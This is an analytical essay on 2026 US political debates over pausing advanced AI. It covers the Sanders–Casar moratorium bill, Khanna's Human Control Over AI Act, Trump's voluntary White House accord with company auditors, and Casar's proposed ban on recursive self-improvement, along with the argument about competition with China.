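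Leading AI executives have said they would accept a joint slowdown. Sen. Bernie Sanders cited one of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down too. These statements make a treaty more plausible, because the companies might not fight it. But they also support Johnson's view of a pause by the United States alone, since both executives would want other countries to take part.

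Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked only for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". China might accept that more readily than a pause, because neither country would have to stop developing AI. The two countries would also learn from inspections whether they could check what the other was doing, which they would need to know before either trusted a ban.

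None of this fully answers Johnson, because the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would begin whether or not China agreed to one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to this, but replied that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason for binding rules, but it does not explain what would happen if China did not pause.

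The risk of a pause depends on how long it lasts. If the United States leads by as much as Trump says, it could stop for a few months and stay ahead. But Congress would have to fund a new department, the Senate would have to confirm its head, and officials would have to write rules and consult the public. This could easily take more than a year, and if the lead were shorter than that, China could catch up before the pause ended. Sanders and Casar could reduce the risk by letting an existing agency issue temporary rules.

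They also propose export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence abroad. These would slow China while American companies waited, and they bring the bill closer to the position of Bannon, who wants to deny China American chips altogether. A Republican who shares Bannon's views on China might find this part of the bill easier to support than the treaty.

Congress can accept the argument about China and still make rules about the cost of AI. Evans used the argument to support the Ratepayer Protection Act, telling the House that the United States needed more data centres to compete, but that the growth must not come at the expense of families struggling with their electricity bills.

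### Warren and Khanna

On 16 September, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause on advanced AI, Stan reported. Like Sanders, she has spent much of her career attacking the power of large corporations, so her support did little to widen the coalition beyond the populist left.

Several events could have prompted her. She spoke the day after the assembly and a few days after Amodei and his competitors had called for a slowdown, and Sanders brought AI experts to brief senators that month. The companies' warnings probably made the most difference, because a senator proposing a pause could then answer critics who called her ignorant of technology by pointing out that the heads of leading AI companies wanted to slow down too.

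Khanna went further on 29 September by announcing his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed, with criminal penalties for violations, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) described the ban as part of a broader plan to regulate the industry. Unlike the ban on superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill, Khanna's would be temporary.

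### The White House accord

Trump seemed at first to rule out any concession. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Fifteen days later he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

The accord's name is confusing because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The accord has nothing to do with banning superintelligence in Sanders's sense. Trump had told the UN that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", and on the day of the accord he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use the new term. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

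The first deadlines came two months later, on 3 December, when the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

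These commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed the deadlines would not be breaking the law. Still, outside auditors could find problems that a company would prefer to hide, and Congress could later make the same audits compulsory. Voluntary commitments also let Trump respond to public alarm without giving up his view that curbs would help China.

Company warnings explain the accord better than populist pressure. Amodei had asked for outside audits in September, and the companies then agreed to hire auditors. The July breach probably also contributed to the accord, because it was one of Amodei's reasons for slowing down. Trump acted without Congress, as Bannon preferred, but neither Sanders nor Bannon got the binding rules he wanted.

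### Casar's narrower ban

In early November, soon after the Democrats won the House and the Senate, Casar returned to the subject by posting "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Reason reported that in an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might win Republican support.

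This proposal followed a technical finding more closely than any particular incident. The day before Casar's post, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had found for March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The election also gave Casar a reason to look for a smaller bill, since his party would soon control what came to a vote.

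A short bill against self-improving AI has a better chance of uniting left and right than the September bill. In signing the Pro-Human AI Declaration, Bannon and many progressives already opposed systems that can improve themselves autonomously. A short bill also would not need to create a cabinet department, which many Republicans would oppose on principle. But Casar spoke only of possible Republican support and had not yet shown that any Republican would sponsor it.

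Casar would also have to define what he wanted to ban. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. If the law covered every use of AI that speeds up AI research, it would prohibit much of what companies already do. If it covered only systems that build their successors without human help, a company could keep one engineer in the process and continue almost as before.

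The argument about China is especially relevant to this ban because, if AI can build better AI, even a small lead could grow quickly. People who see AI as a race will therefore be particularly reluctant to give up self-improving AI. Trump is one of them, and Casar would need his signature unless two-thirds of both chambers supported the bill.
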